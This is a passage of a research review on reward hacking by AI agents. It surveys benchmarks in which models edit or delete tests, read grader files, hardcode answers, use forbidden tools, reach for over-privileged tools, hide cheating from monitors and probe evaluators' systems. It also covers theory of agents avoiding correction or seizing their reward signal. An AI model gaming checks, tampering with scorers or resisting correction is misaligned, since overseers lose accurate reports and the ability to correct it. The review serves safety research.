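Contact with other agents can make gaming the measure both easier and more rewarding. If agents share files, one can find a shortcut and the rest can copy it. If they compete, spying can increase the reward. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants opportunities for cheating in test environments. In one variant, a hidden file contains both competitors' instructions, and an agent can read its opponent's with ordinary file commands. In another, the agent can edit them.

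*The Verification Horizon*, a paper by the Qwen Team, gives some idea of which shortcuts help a model pass tests. The team reviewed its model's attempts at programming tasks after removing several known leaks. The model passed the tests in 60% of all attempts, and in 72% of those where it retrieved material containing the solution. It passed in only 41% of attempts where it tampered with the program that ran the tests, and in 47% where it tampered with the expected results. The team attributes these low rates to its safeguards, which seem to have removed much of the benefit of tampering. The model may also have tampered more often on tasks it was already failing, so the figures can't show how much tampering would have helped on an average task.

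These shortcuts depend little on the number of tools, since a single tool that runs any command can open all of them on a badly protected machine. Adding tools that look up the weather in different cities may open none, even if there are a hundred. T is therefore a poor measure of the danger, and developers can block the shortcuts directly, which takes less work than checking every pair. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a set of long programming tasks, lets the agent keep its tools but runs its code under an account that can neither read the expected outputs nor write to the reward file. The grader shuts down the agent's processes before it calculates the reward, and gives zero if fewer tests run than expected. On tasks that reward speed, it also generates new inputs during grading and uses different ones to check correctness and speed, so the program can't store answers during one check and return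 them in the other.

### What Lin and Schmid wrote

Wang and Huang present Proposition 2 as a formal version of what practitioners have observed, such as the warning about access to tools in Junyang (Justin) Lin's essay *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*. Lin calls reward hacking the hardest challenge in training agents that use tools. A model that can search may look up the answers during training. A coding agent may find later versions of the code in the project's records, or misuse its logs. Lin warns that hidden leaks in an environment can make a model look superhuman when it is learning to cheat.

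Lin's examples are all shortcuts to points, and none involves an unscored interaction between two tools. The essay therefore supports the general conclusion that tools make hacking more dangerous, but not the mechanism that Wang and Huang propose. Lin says that better tools "enlarge the attack surface" and expects the next research bottlenecks to include environment design and evaluator robustness. Improving these would address leaks and weak scorers without requiring developers to evaluate every pair of tools.

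The other practitioner is Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind. In *The importance of Agent Harness in 2026*, published in January of that year, Schmid argues that companies will compete through the records their harnesses capture of agents at work, because developers can use each failure late in a long task to train the next model. Wang and Huang infer from this that evaluation has become the binding constraint. However, the post does not discuss reward hacking. It is about reliability, and specifically about models that drift off course after fifty or a hundred tool calls, which short benchmarks rarely detect.

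Parts of the post count against Proposition 2. Schmid writes that a harness turns vague, multi-step work into structured data that developers can log and grade, which would make each check less work. Schmid also reports that after the software company Vercel removed 80% of its agent's tools, the agent took fewer steps and responded faster. Developers choose how many tools an agent has, and they have reasons besides reward hacking to limit the number.

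### Cheaper honest work and cheaper checks

Lin also argues that thinking with tools is "simply more useful" than thinking without them, because the model can search, run experiments, inspect the results and revise its work. These abilities make both honest work and cheating easier.

In Wang and Huang's model, a tool can help even a quality that nobody scores. In the billing example with λ at 0.5, unscored security work got 11% of the effort. Suppose the company adds a scanner that doubles the results of work on security. Effort depends on each quality's effective weight multiplied by the productivity of work on it, and the scanner makes this product equal for all three qualities, so security gets a third of the effort. The total value of the work on a budget of 1 rises from 3.33 to 4.62. If the company instead buys a tool that doubles the results of work on speed, security's share falls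 to 5%, although the total value still rises, to 4.80. The scanner helps only because λ is below 1. At λ = 1, the agent would follow only the score and leave the scanner unused.

Tools can improve the evaluation too. The AI judge that the Qwen Team used to remove badly specified tasks could read a project's files, run commands and examine the tests. The team's monitor relies on a record of every command, file and network connection an agent makes or uses through its tools, and a model that only returns an answer leaves no such record.

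The clearest case in *The Verification Horizon* concerns web pages. When a judge looked only at source code and still images, the model learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. The team then built a judge that opens the page in a browser, clicks the buttons, fills in the forms and grades what happens. Training against this judge raised scores on test tasks, and code length stayed stable.

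Checking a page by clicking through it takes more resources than reading its code. The Qwen Team considered a judge that would choose each click after seeing the result of the last, but found that it required too many resources and was too prone to accumulating errors. Its judge instead plans all the actions in advance, so it cannot change the plan if something unexpected appears on the page.

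## Experiments on tools, task length and capability

Wang and Huang propose testing their claim about tools by giving the same model more and more tools and measuring the unscored qualities of its work. No published study appears to have done this. Researchers have tested parts of the claim by varying whether an agent has tools at all, how long or difficult its task is, and which model or software it runs on.

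### What a direct test would need

The billing company could run the experiment by keeping its twenty tests as the score and giving the agent 5, 20 and then 100 tools. Reviewers would grade each fix for security, clarity and honest reporting. The company would have to retrain the agent with each set of tools, because Proposition 2 describes an agent that has adapted to its evaluation. Wu and Tang's small models rarely rewrote the tests if they had trained without permission to do so, so an experiment that added tools only after training could miss the effect.

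The experiment would also have to distinguish neglect from confusion, since a long list of tools makes it harder to choose the right one. In *HumanMCP* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash found the right tool 98.4% of the time in a list of 10 and 88.2% of the time in a list of 100. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026) cites a stress test with 49 to 741 tools in which performance dropped by 7% to 85%. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy fell sharply on tasks with many tools, though those tasks were also harder. These figures all measure success at the assigned task, which evaluations normally score. If more tools lowered the billing agent's test results and its security work equally, confusion could explain both, but a larger fall in security work would be evidence for Wang and Huang.

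The closest existing comparison is between models with and without tools. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two older open models requests to transfer money. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting larger sums. Without tools, Llama 3.1 never advised breaking the rules. With one tool for transfers and another for keeping a log, it broke them or tried to in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on the type of request. In one example, a model without tools refused to move $2,000, but with tools it made two transfers of $1,000. However, a model without tools can't transfer anything, so the experiment compares what models say with what they do, and it gave the agents no score to raise.

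Hacking does not depend on having tools either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train two models on programming tasks deliberately made hackable. The models had tools during training, but afterwards they also hacked programming problems without them. On the same set of problems, one model's hacking rate was 52% after the hackable tasks and 0.5% after ordinary coding practice, while the other's was 13% and 6.4%. Hacking seems to depend heavily on what the training rewards, even when the models no longer have tools.

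### The same tools with different training

Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark, published in May 2026, gives every model the same three tools: a command line, a Python interpreter, and a way to read and write files. The tasks include cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Files meant for the grader sit close to the task files, which Thaman says copies common practice. A program searches the record of each run for exploits such as reading the grader's files, faking an intermediate result or editing the scoring code, and counts them even if the final answer is correct.

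Thaman tested 13 models released by the end of 2025. Their exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Skill at the tasks explains little of this variation. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 solved the most tasks, 88.5% and 87.9%, but the exploit rate was 0% for Opus 4.5 and 11.8% for o3.

Training probably explains more. *EvalSafetyGap* compares R1-Zero with its sibling model DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3's exploit rate was only 0.6%, and the gap between the two models was similar in all four families of tasks. Both models had the same tools, so tools can't explain the gap.

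The two training procedures differ in more than their use of reinforcement learning, so Thaman does not attribute the whole difference to it. Among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, those that rely more on reinforcement learning for reasoning also have higher rates. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which relies less on it, had a rate of 0.9%. But these models also differ in age and capability.

### Unchecked steps and harder tasks

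Thaman also linked the tasks into chains of up to seven steps, in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. Models rarely used exploits in chains of one or two steps and used them somewhat more often in chains of three or four. The rate jumped at five steps, then levelled off. In the first four steps, agents can check their own work, for example by counting records. The fifth step is the first where the grader checks the work against data or limits that the agent can't test for itself. Thaman concludes that shortcuts become more attractive when agents can't tell whether their honest work has succeeded.

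The levelling-off supports this reading, since an effect of length alone should have kept growing at six and seven steps. But every family of tasks has its first hidden check at step five, so the design can't fully separate the two explanations. Moving the hidden check to step two in some chains would separate them. The samples are also small. Thaman ran five chains of each length per model, so the average rate of 8.1% at five steps amounts to about five chains out of 65.

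The evidence on difficulty is stronger. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with two to ten times as much data, more decoys, and tighter limits on time and memory. The same shortcuts remained available. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, including these five:

| Model | Exploit rate on standard tasks | Exploit rate on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
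| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be significant individually. But if rises and falls were equally likely, 13 rises out of 13 would occur about once in 8,000 experiments. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder tasks and 12 on the standard ones, so shortcuts saved more work on the harder tasks. By the same logic, a tool that made honest work easier should reduce hacking, an effect that Wang and Huang's count of tools can't represent.

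Remedies for cheating can also be less effective on harder tasks. ImpossibleBench is a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) summarises its results for GPT-5. Telling the model to stop and report such conflicts reduced cheating from 92% to 1% on simple tasks, but only from 66% to 54% on tasks set in a whole software project. Giving the model the option to ask a person for help reduced cheating on the project tasks to 9%.

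Larger tasks do not always lead to more reward hacking, however. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and AI judges classified 57.1% of the solutions as reward hacking. The rate fell as the datasets grew. It also ranged from 16.3% to 82.5% across types of task, so any average depends heavily on which tasks the designers chose.

### Closing shortcuts without removing tools

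Thaman tried four defences against the exploits. The first restricted which files agents could read. The second randomised details such as file names, so that agents had to carry them from one step to the next. The third protected the grader and made it reject malformed answers. The fourth checked that agents had carried out each step.

Used alone, each defence reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to between 3.8% and 5.2%. All four together reduced it to 0.8%. If each had removed the same share of the remaining exploits as it did alone, the combined rate would have been about 1.3%, so the combination worked slightly better than the separate results predicted. The share of tasks solved was 83.2% without the defences and 82.8% with them, a difference well within chance.

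The agents still had all three tools, so this is good evidence that hacking depends on what an agent can reach with its tools as well as how many it has. It also supports Lin's emphasis on environment design over Wang and Huang's count of interactions.

Some defences reduce honest success as well as cheating. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* reports that hiding the tests had this effect in ImpossibleBench. A likely reason for the difference is that programmers normally use tests to find their mistakes, while nobody needs the grader's private files to search a log. Thaman also expects the defences to bring diminishing returns unless developers keep improving them as models find subtler exploits.

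### Tempting an agent whose honest work fails

Cheating rates are much higher for newer models on *CHEATBENCH*, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents in ten categories, including mathematics, creative writing, protein design and chess. Most tasks contain a planted clue that leads to forbidden help. In one, the agent competes against other players to work out a photograph's location from what it shows, and the image's metadata point to a file of coordinates. Trying to read the file counts as cheating, even if the agent later admits it, but noticing the clue doesn't.

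The average cheating rate across the categories was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 47% for GPT-6 Astra and 78% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Rates also varied widely between categories. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every office-work run but in only 2% of board games. In one protein-design run, Claude Opus 5 reasoned that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission because using it would misrepresent its own abilities, but then opened the file as its next action.

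In several task categories, agents can't pass by working honestly. The photograph checker compares answers with random coordinates instead of the real location. A jigsaw checker rejects the correct number of pieces, and the protein checker accepts only a few planted sequences. Phan and colleagues made these tasks look possible so that agents would not treat them as broken. The cheating rates on these tasks therefore measure what agents do after honest attempts keep failing, and would overstate how often the same agents cheat on tasks they can solve.

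The wording of a task also has a large effect. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to the instructions, GPT-6 Astra's rate fell from 47% to 3% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 46% to 13%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 75% to 59%, and it rose to 80% when the added sentence instead told the model to do its own work. In a separate chess experiment, when a sentence asking the agent to beat the best chess programs was changed to refer to "other players", GPT-6 Astra's use of a forbidden chess engine fell from 90% to 15% of games, with 20 games for each wording. Each comparison used the same model and tools.

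Phan and colleagues also compared two earlier models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three newer ones on matched tasks. The newer models found more of the planted clues and were more likely to cheat when they found one. Better searching would raise the cheating rate even if a model's willingness to cheat stayed the same. For example, if one agent finds the clue in 40% of its runs and another in 80%, and each uses half the clues it finds, the first will cheat in 20% of its runs and the second in 40%.

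Two earlier models are too few to establish a trend, and the results vary by task. GPT-5 cheated in 5% of protein-design runs, compared with 70% for GPT-6 Astra. In creative writing, GPT-5 cheated more often, in 95% of runs compared with 35% for GPT-6 Astra.

A cheating rate depends on both the model and its harness, and changing the harness can matter more than changing the model. Phan and colleagues ran each of six models in both its developer's own harness and a general one, Terminus-2. Muse Spark 1.3's average cheating rate rose from 42% to 97%. The averages for the other five changed by less than 12 percentage points, and GPT-6 Astra's fell slightly. Harnesses can differ in their instructions and interfaces as well as their tools, so the result doesn't show which difference affected Muse Spark.

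### Capability and cheating do not always rise together

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking skills by asking them to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated environment. Each task limits what the model may attack and how. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports how often an AI monitor, which reviewed the models' reasoning and actions, found them breaking these limits. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat in some runs, but more capable models did not try more often. AISI infers that details of training, including training meant to align a model with human aims, substantially affect cheating.

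The monitor can miss attempts, and models often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning. If more capable models are better at avoiding detection, the actual rate of attempts could rise while the detected rate stays steady. AISI adds that even at a constant rate, the consequences could grow, because a more capable model may cheat in more damaging ways. In one task that was accidentally impossible, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

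In larger projects, features can pass their own tests but fail when used together. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 30 programming projects, ranging from a reader for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. Agents can see tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests check the same features in combination, without adding any requirements. The paper measures reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates. In one database project, joining tables and grouping rows each worked, but queries that did both failed. The agent passed all the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 percentage points.

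All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap tended to be smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. The gap grew with project size. A tenfold increase in lines of code added about 27 points to its 90th percentile, the level that a tenth of runs exceed. Size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

This result comes closest of all these to supporting Wang and Huang's mechanism, with software features in place of tools. Zhao and colleagues likewise argue that the connections between features multiply much faster than the tests of single features. In their benchmark, the shortest projects average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code and the longest average 54 for 45,600, so visible tests per thousand lines fall from about ten to just over one.

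Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, which should have closed the gap if missing rewards were its only cause. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points in a database project, grew by 25 points in a compiler project, and barely changed in several others. Some agents evidently couldn't make the features work together even when they were scored on it. Part of the gap is therefore due to a lack of skill, which may also be why stronger models have smaller gaps.

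Deliberate exploits were rare, but one shows how selecting for a score can discard honest work. An agent working on the compiler project wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. In the same run, it produced a 2,900-line table that returned stored answers for the visible test programs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept the table because it had the higher visible score. Giving agents more steps to improve their programs did not reliably remove the gap between visible and hidden scores, and sometimes widened it.

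### Tools with more power than the task needs

An agent can also neglect an unscored quality by choosing the wrong tool. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight models on 544 scenarios from an earlier benchmark. Each scenario offers three ordinary tools and three with more power than the task needs, and any of the six can complete the task. For example, to change an employee's manager, an agent can submit the usual personnel form or write directly to the database and bypass its checks. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call works.

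Models turned to a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in anywhere from 1.5% of scenarios, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, to 63.4%, for Qwen3-30B-A3B. When every tool worked at the first attempt, the Qwen model used a powerful one in only 6.1% of scenarios, so tool failures caused most of its bad choices.

These choices aren't reward hacking in the usual sense, because the agent has no score to exploit and the powerful tool completes the task. But an owner would want an agent to use no more power than it needs, and a test of task completion doesn't measure that. Every scenario has six tools, so the experiment doesn't show whether the problem grows with the number of tools.

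Parkinson and colleagues also tried labelling each tool with its level of power. Early use of powerful tools fell from 38.4% to 19.1% for Qwen3.5-397B, but mostly because the model tried each ordinary tool once before using a powerful one. Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least power necessary worked better, raising the share of scenarios that the model completed without any powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

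A model can look good on one measure and bad on another. In 18.0% of scenarios, Kimi K2.5 turned to a powerful tool early, but it used one at some point in 87.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used one at all, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks because it usually stopped after the temporary errors and reported them.

### Comparing the rates

One way to compare these experiments is to break the expected harm from a single run into four parts:

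expected harm = P(finding a shortcut) × P(taking it once found) × P(success) × harm if successful

The first two parts together give the rate of attempts. The earlier models in CheatBench were lower on both parts. AISI measured attempts without separating the two parts and found no trend with capability across a different set of models and tasks. These findings are compatible because training can make a model less willing to take shortcuts while its growing skill helps it find more of them.

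Harm can grow even if the rate of attempts stays constant. Suppose an agent tries to cheat in 10% of its runs, one attempt in five succeeds, and each success costs the company $1,000. The expected loss is $20 per run. If a more capable successor tries just as often but succeeds four times in five and does twice the damage each time, the expected loss is $160 per run. No experiment here measured all four parts for the same models, so AISI's warning about harm is still a forecast.

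The large difference between Thaman's rates and CheatBench's is partly due to the newer models, but probably also to how likely honest work is to succeed. Models in Thaman's study solved between 76% and 89% of the standard tasks, while several of CheatBench's checkers reject every honest answer. In Gomez's experiment on faulty tests, hacking was close to zero on control problems with sound tests. SpecBench's gap differs from a hacking rate because an agent that tries its best and fails can also have a large gap.

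SpecBench partly supports the idea behind the tools claim, that interactions outgrow the tests and the unscored ones then suffer, but it varies program size rather than the number of tools, and the gap it measures includes inability as well as hacking. The other experiments better support Lin's warning that agents become more dangerous when their tools can reach answers, graders or powerful systems. They give no reason to expect hacking to grow with the number of tools alone, let alone without bound. Thaman's experiments used three tools throughout, yet exploit rates ranged from 0% to 22.3% depending on the model and the difficulty of the task. In Gomez's study, adding a tool for reporting faulty tests reduced hacking.

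## Gaming a measure, making work harder to judge, and tampering with the scorer

Many of the experiments pool quite different acts into one rate. Developers need to separate such acts because they call for different remedies.

An agent games a measure when it moves effort towards whatever earns points without changing the tests, raters or records. The billing agent does this when it spends every hour on its tests and none on security. It can also make its work harder to judge, so that the same evaluators learn less from looking at it, as when it spreads a ten-line repair over forty files. It tampers when it alters the scorer or the scorer's inputs or records, for example by deleting a failing test.

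Wang and Huang's Goodhart regime is gaming. In their Campbell regime, the agent spends effort on reducing what the evaluation can detect. It does this by producing work that is harder to assess, "not by modifying the evaluator's code". Tampering with the scorer belongs to neither regime. Wang and Huang blur this distinction, because they list an agent that can modify its own evaluation system as an extension covered by their conjectures but later exclude changes to the evaluator's code. Since most discussion of corrupted measurement is about tampering, readers can easily mistake their conjecture for a claim about agents that rewrite their graders.

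### Six cases from the billing program

Two tests sort most cases. If the work would get a different score from a fresh copy of the evaluation that the agent had never touched, the agent tampered with the scorer. If it would get a different score from evaluators who applied the same criteria with unlimited time and skill, the work was hard to judge.

| What the agent does | Fresh copy of the evaluation | Unlimited time and skill | Kind |
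|---|---|---|---|
| Prints the expected totals for the visible test invoices | Same score | Same score | Gaming |
| Writes needlessly intricate code for a human reviewer | Same score | Lower score | Harder to judge |
| Flatters a human rater | Depends | Depends | Any of the three |
| Edits a failing test so that it passes | Lower score | Lower score | Tampering |
| Crashes the grader, which then records a pass | Depends | Lower score | Tampering |
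| Deletes a log that a monitor reads | Lower score | Lower score | Tampering |

Flattery is the hardest case to classify because it can do any of the three. If raters would still prefer the flattering report after careful thought, the agent is gaming their taste. If the praise distracts them from a fault they would otherwise have noticed, it makes the work harder to judge. Over many reports, flattery could also change the rater, who might become fond of the agent and mark all its later work generously. That would be tampering with the scorer, because a fresh rater would give the same work lower marks.

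The fresh-copy question doesn't handle the crash well. If the agent's program produces so much output that any grader runs out of memory, a fresh copy of the grader will crash too. It still makes sense to call this tampering, because the grader never finished its check. If the grader counts a crash as a failure, the agent gains nothing and the crash is probably an accident.

Deleting a log tampers with the scorer only if some part of the evaluation uses that log. Otherwise, it is cleanup or perhaps damage. An agent that chooses a method that leaves no log makes its work harder to judge without altering any record.

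Whether an edit counts as tampering also depends on permission. A programmer who corrects a wrong test, as the job requires, also changes the score. An edit is tampering if it breaks a condition the company relied on when it trusted the score, for example that nobody would change the tests.

Skalse and colleagues call the line between gaming and tampering "somewhat imprecise", because a reward function could in principle penalise every form of tampering whose effects it can detect. If the billing company gives a score of zero to any submission with an edited test file, editing the file becomes another low-scoring action. The line therefore depends on what counts as part of the scorer, but it still helps a developer decide what to protect.

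### Whether intent matters

None of these definitions mentions intent. Wang and Huang distinguish two ways an agent's work can become harder to evaluate. In passive degradation, a more capable agent's work is harder to evaluate simply because it is more complex. In strategic degradation, which is the only kind that belongs to the Campbell regime, the agent spends resources to make its work harder to evaluate.

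A case between the two can arise when a reviewer misses more faults in intricate code. Training then reinforces intricate code, and the agent ends up writing it without ever having planned to confuse anyone. From outside, this looks like a strategy, because the agent puts effort into intricacy and is rewarded for it.

The company could test for this by training two copies of the agent, one with a human reviewer and one with only automatic tests. If both write equally intricate code, the intricacy is probably a by-product of skill or habit, and the company needs better reviewers or tools. If only the agent with the reviewer writes intricate code, the reward is causing it, and the company should change what the reviewer rewards. An agent that plans to mislead poses a further problem because it may behave differently once it notices the test. Intent therefore matters more for predicting an agent's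 future behavior than for classifying its past behavior.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant instead classify failures by the reason a proxy stops tracking the goal. Their "regulator", the party that relies on the proxy, corresponds to the principal here.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus random error, so choosing the highest scores also selects lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. If quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, a program that scores 4 has an expected quality of only 2, but it is still a better choice than one that scores 3. However, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if very large errors are common enough compared with very high quality, then among the top scores, higher scores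 go with lower quality.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves into a range where the old relation no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the relation, as when a builder chooses a site by its wind speed and then puts up so many windmills that the wind drops. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals causes the failure.

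These categories do not match the three kinds of behaviour one to one. All three behaviours count as adversarial when an agent does them for the sake of reward. A teacher changing grades is causal Goodhart if the teacher is the regulator, and adversarial Goodhart if the teacher is an agent being judged by someone else. Making work harder to judge has no category of its own, but it resembles the wind gauge, because the agent pushes its work beyond the range in which the reviewer can judge it accurately.

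The meaning of "adversarial Goodhart" has also shifted. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the term for a model actively manipulating the proxy, and treats this as unlikely to appear because the models of the time were too weak. Manheim and Garrabrant's category is wider and includes ordinary gaming.

### How well the names fit

The collapse that Goodhart saw at the Bank of England, which the Bank's own new regime helped cause, is closest to causal Goodhart. In Wang and Huang's Goodhart regime, no relation has to collapse, and the tests can measure correctness as well as before while the agent neglects security.

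The name "Campbell" fits worse, because Wang and Huang's Campbell regime covers only making work harder to judge, and neither of Campbell's examples involves that. Police officers left complaints unrecorded, which is tampering with records, and contractors in Texarkana taught the answers to test questions, which is gaming.

Manheim and Garrabrant use "Campbell's Law" in a different sense. Their agent knows which measure the regulator will use and makes its own goal correlate with the errors in that measure. Suppose a supplier wants its paid software library in the billing program. It adds the library only to candidate programs that happen to do well on the tests for reasons unrelated to quality. When the company picks the program with the best test results, it tends to get the library too, although nobody offered the supplier a reward for good results. Manheim and Garrabrant admit that their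 categories do not match what the laws' originators discussed.

### When the reward itself may be false

The theory of tampering begins with an agent whose observed reward may differ from its true reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) links the two rewards in every situation with a corruption function that the agent doesn't know. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The framework also covers gaming, as when a boat-racing program scored highly by circling to hit the same targets while losing every race.

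They measure performance by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the facts. Their impossibility result applies when every true reward and every corruption is possible. In that case, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest that any agent could have, so no agent can do much better than the worst one.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. Suppose baking cakes is worth 1 and showering 0 in the original world, and these values are swapped in the mirror world. A robot that bakes 70% of the time and showers the rest of the time loses 0.3 in the original world and 0.7 in the mirror world. Splitting its time equally limits the loss to 0.5 in either world, half of what the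 worst robot loses.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues do not find this surprising, since allowing every corruption removes any connection between what the agent observes and what is true. Their next result is more troubling because it allows only two corrupt situations, lets the agent move freely and makes good situations plentiful. The agent also tries to maximise true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence. In the worst case, its average regret is still 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of situations that might be corrupt, so with 100 of them it is 0.99. The agent settles in the situation that looks best on the evidence, and nothing it observes can reveal that this situation is corrupt, so it can end up with a corrupted reward without trying to corrupt it.

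One remedy is to let the agent learn about a situation from outside it. The robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. If at most q situations are corrupt, the agent can learn a situation's true reward by observing it from one that is known to be safe, or from more than 2q others. With up to three corrupt sources, seven reports are enough, because at least four are correct and agree. This works only if the limit on corruption holds, so running seven graders on one machine doesn't protect against an agent that controls the machine.

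Another remedy, quantilisation, has the agent choose at random among the situations whose observed reward is above a cutoff. If a corrupt situation has the highest observed reward, an agent that maximises reward will seek it out, but a random choice will probably miss it. If good situations are plentiful and a share s of all situations is corrupt, a suitable cutoff keeps average regret to at most 1 − (1 − √s)². This bound is about 6% when one situation in a thousand is corrupt, but 53% when one in ten is. Quantilisation therefore suits an environment with a few undiscovered faults better than one where many shortcuts earn the maximum reward.

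### Removing the incentive to tamper

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) ask which designs would give an agent no reason to tamper, however capable it became. They exclude gaming and divide tampering into two types. An agent can change the reward function, either through its code or through the feedback that trains it. It can also falsify the function's inputs, as when a self-driving car exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.

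They analyse both with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from the agent's decisions through parts of the world to its reward. An agent has an instrumental goal to change something if it can change it and the change would raise its reward. Such a goal requires a path of arrows from a decision, through that thing, to the reward. The diagrams can therefore show that a design creates no incentive to tamper, but a path doesn't prove that there is one, because the change could leave the reward unchanged or lower it.

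In the billing example, one way the agent can change its score is by editing the test file. If 18 of the 20 tests pass, deleting the other two raises the pass rate from 90% to 100%. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues discuss an agent that judges every plan by its current reward function, a design they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Such an agent gains nothing by deleting the two tests, because that plan still scores 90% under the current tests. The design does nothing to prevent gaming, however, since a plan to recognise the test invoices scores 100% under the same tests.

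Judging plans by the current reward function can also lead an agent to avoid correction. In a small simulated world, an agent's reward function mistakenly favours collecting rocks at first, and a user will correct it to favour diamonds if the agent passes by. An ordinary agent changes its own settings so that it gets points for both. An agent that judges plans by its current function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If that agent instead plans as though the current function will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

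That last result requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the function, for example, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate.

Other designs have the agent treat the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed but unknown intended reward. Such an agent has an incentive to get better evidence rather than false evidence, but it might interrogate the user by force. Its designers must also correctly specify how feedback relates to what the user wants. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest guarding against false inputs by basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. The car with the faulty GPS would then get no reward, because it correctly believes that it hasn't arrived. But someone would have to read those beliefs accurately, or the agent could game the reading.

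These guarantees apply to agents that choose plans by predicting reward. Developers usually train a coding agent on the score it received, so if deleting a test earned full marks, training reinforces the deletion whatever the agent predicted. A company can get part of the benefit by scoring with a protected copy of the original tests. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues do not expect isolation to hold indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

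### The argument that advanced agents will tamper

A diagram can't establish that an agent will tamper. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, try to show that a sufficiently advanced one would, using six premises:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person would.
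2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts on them rationally.
3. It has no strong initial bias towards the goal its designers meant over the goal of receiving the signal.
4. An experiment that tells these two goals apart costs it little.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. An advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game it is possible to win.

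Suppose the billing agent has seen high scores only after correct repairs. This fits both the hypothesis that correct repairs produce reward and the hypothesis that reward is whatever number arrives from the scoring file. The agent can test them by writing a high number into the file once. If the reward matches that number, the first hypothesis is wrong. No result can refute the second, because the agent learns only from the numbers that arrive. It therefore has reason to take control of the file.

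The first four premises explain the agent's motive, and the last two explain its means and the danger to people. An agent that wants to be as sure as possible of its reward can always use more resources to protect its reward signal. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* explains that, under two assumptions, such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

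The third premise is the most open to dispute. Developers train a language model on human writing before it receives reward, so it may already have a good concept of a correct repair and tend to produce one. Designers can also build in such a bias deliberately, as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues do when they specify how feedback relates to the intended reward. Cohen and colleagues' argument then becomes a warning about what happens if that specification is wrong.

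The second premise assumes that the agent benefits from what it learns. An agent that works on one task for an hour and then stops has little time to use the result of an experiment. Cohen and colleagues consider such short horizons as a possible solution, along with imitating people, quantilisation, aversion to risk and learning goals from human behaviour, but have concerns about all of them. Training can also lead to tampering without the agent planning an experiment. If one attempt in a thousand happens to alter the scoring file, the algorithm reinforces that behaviour.

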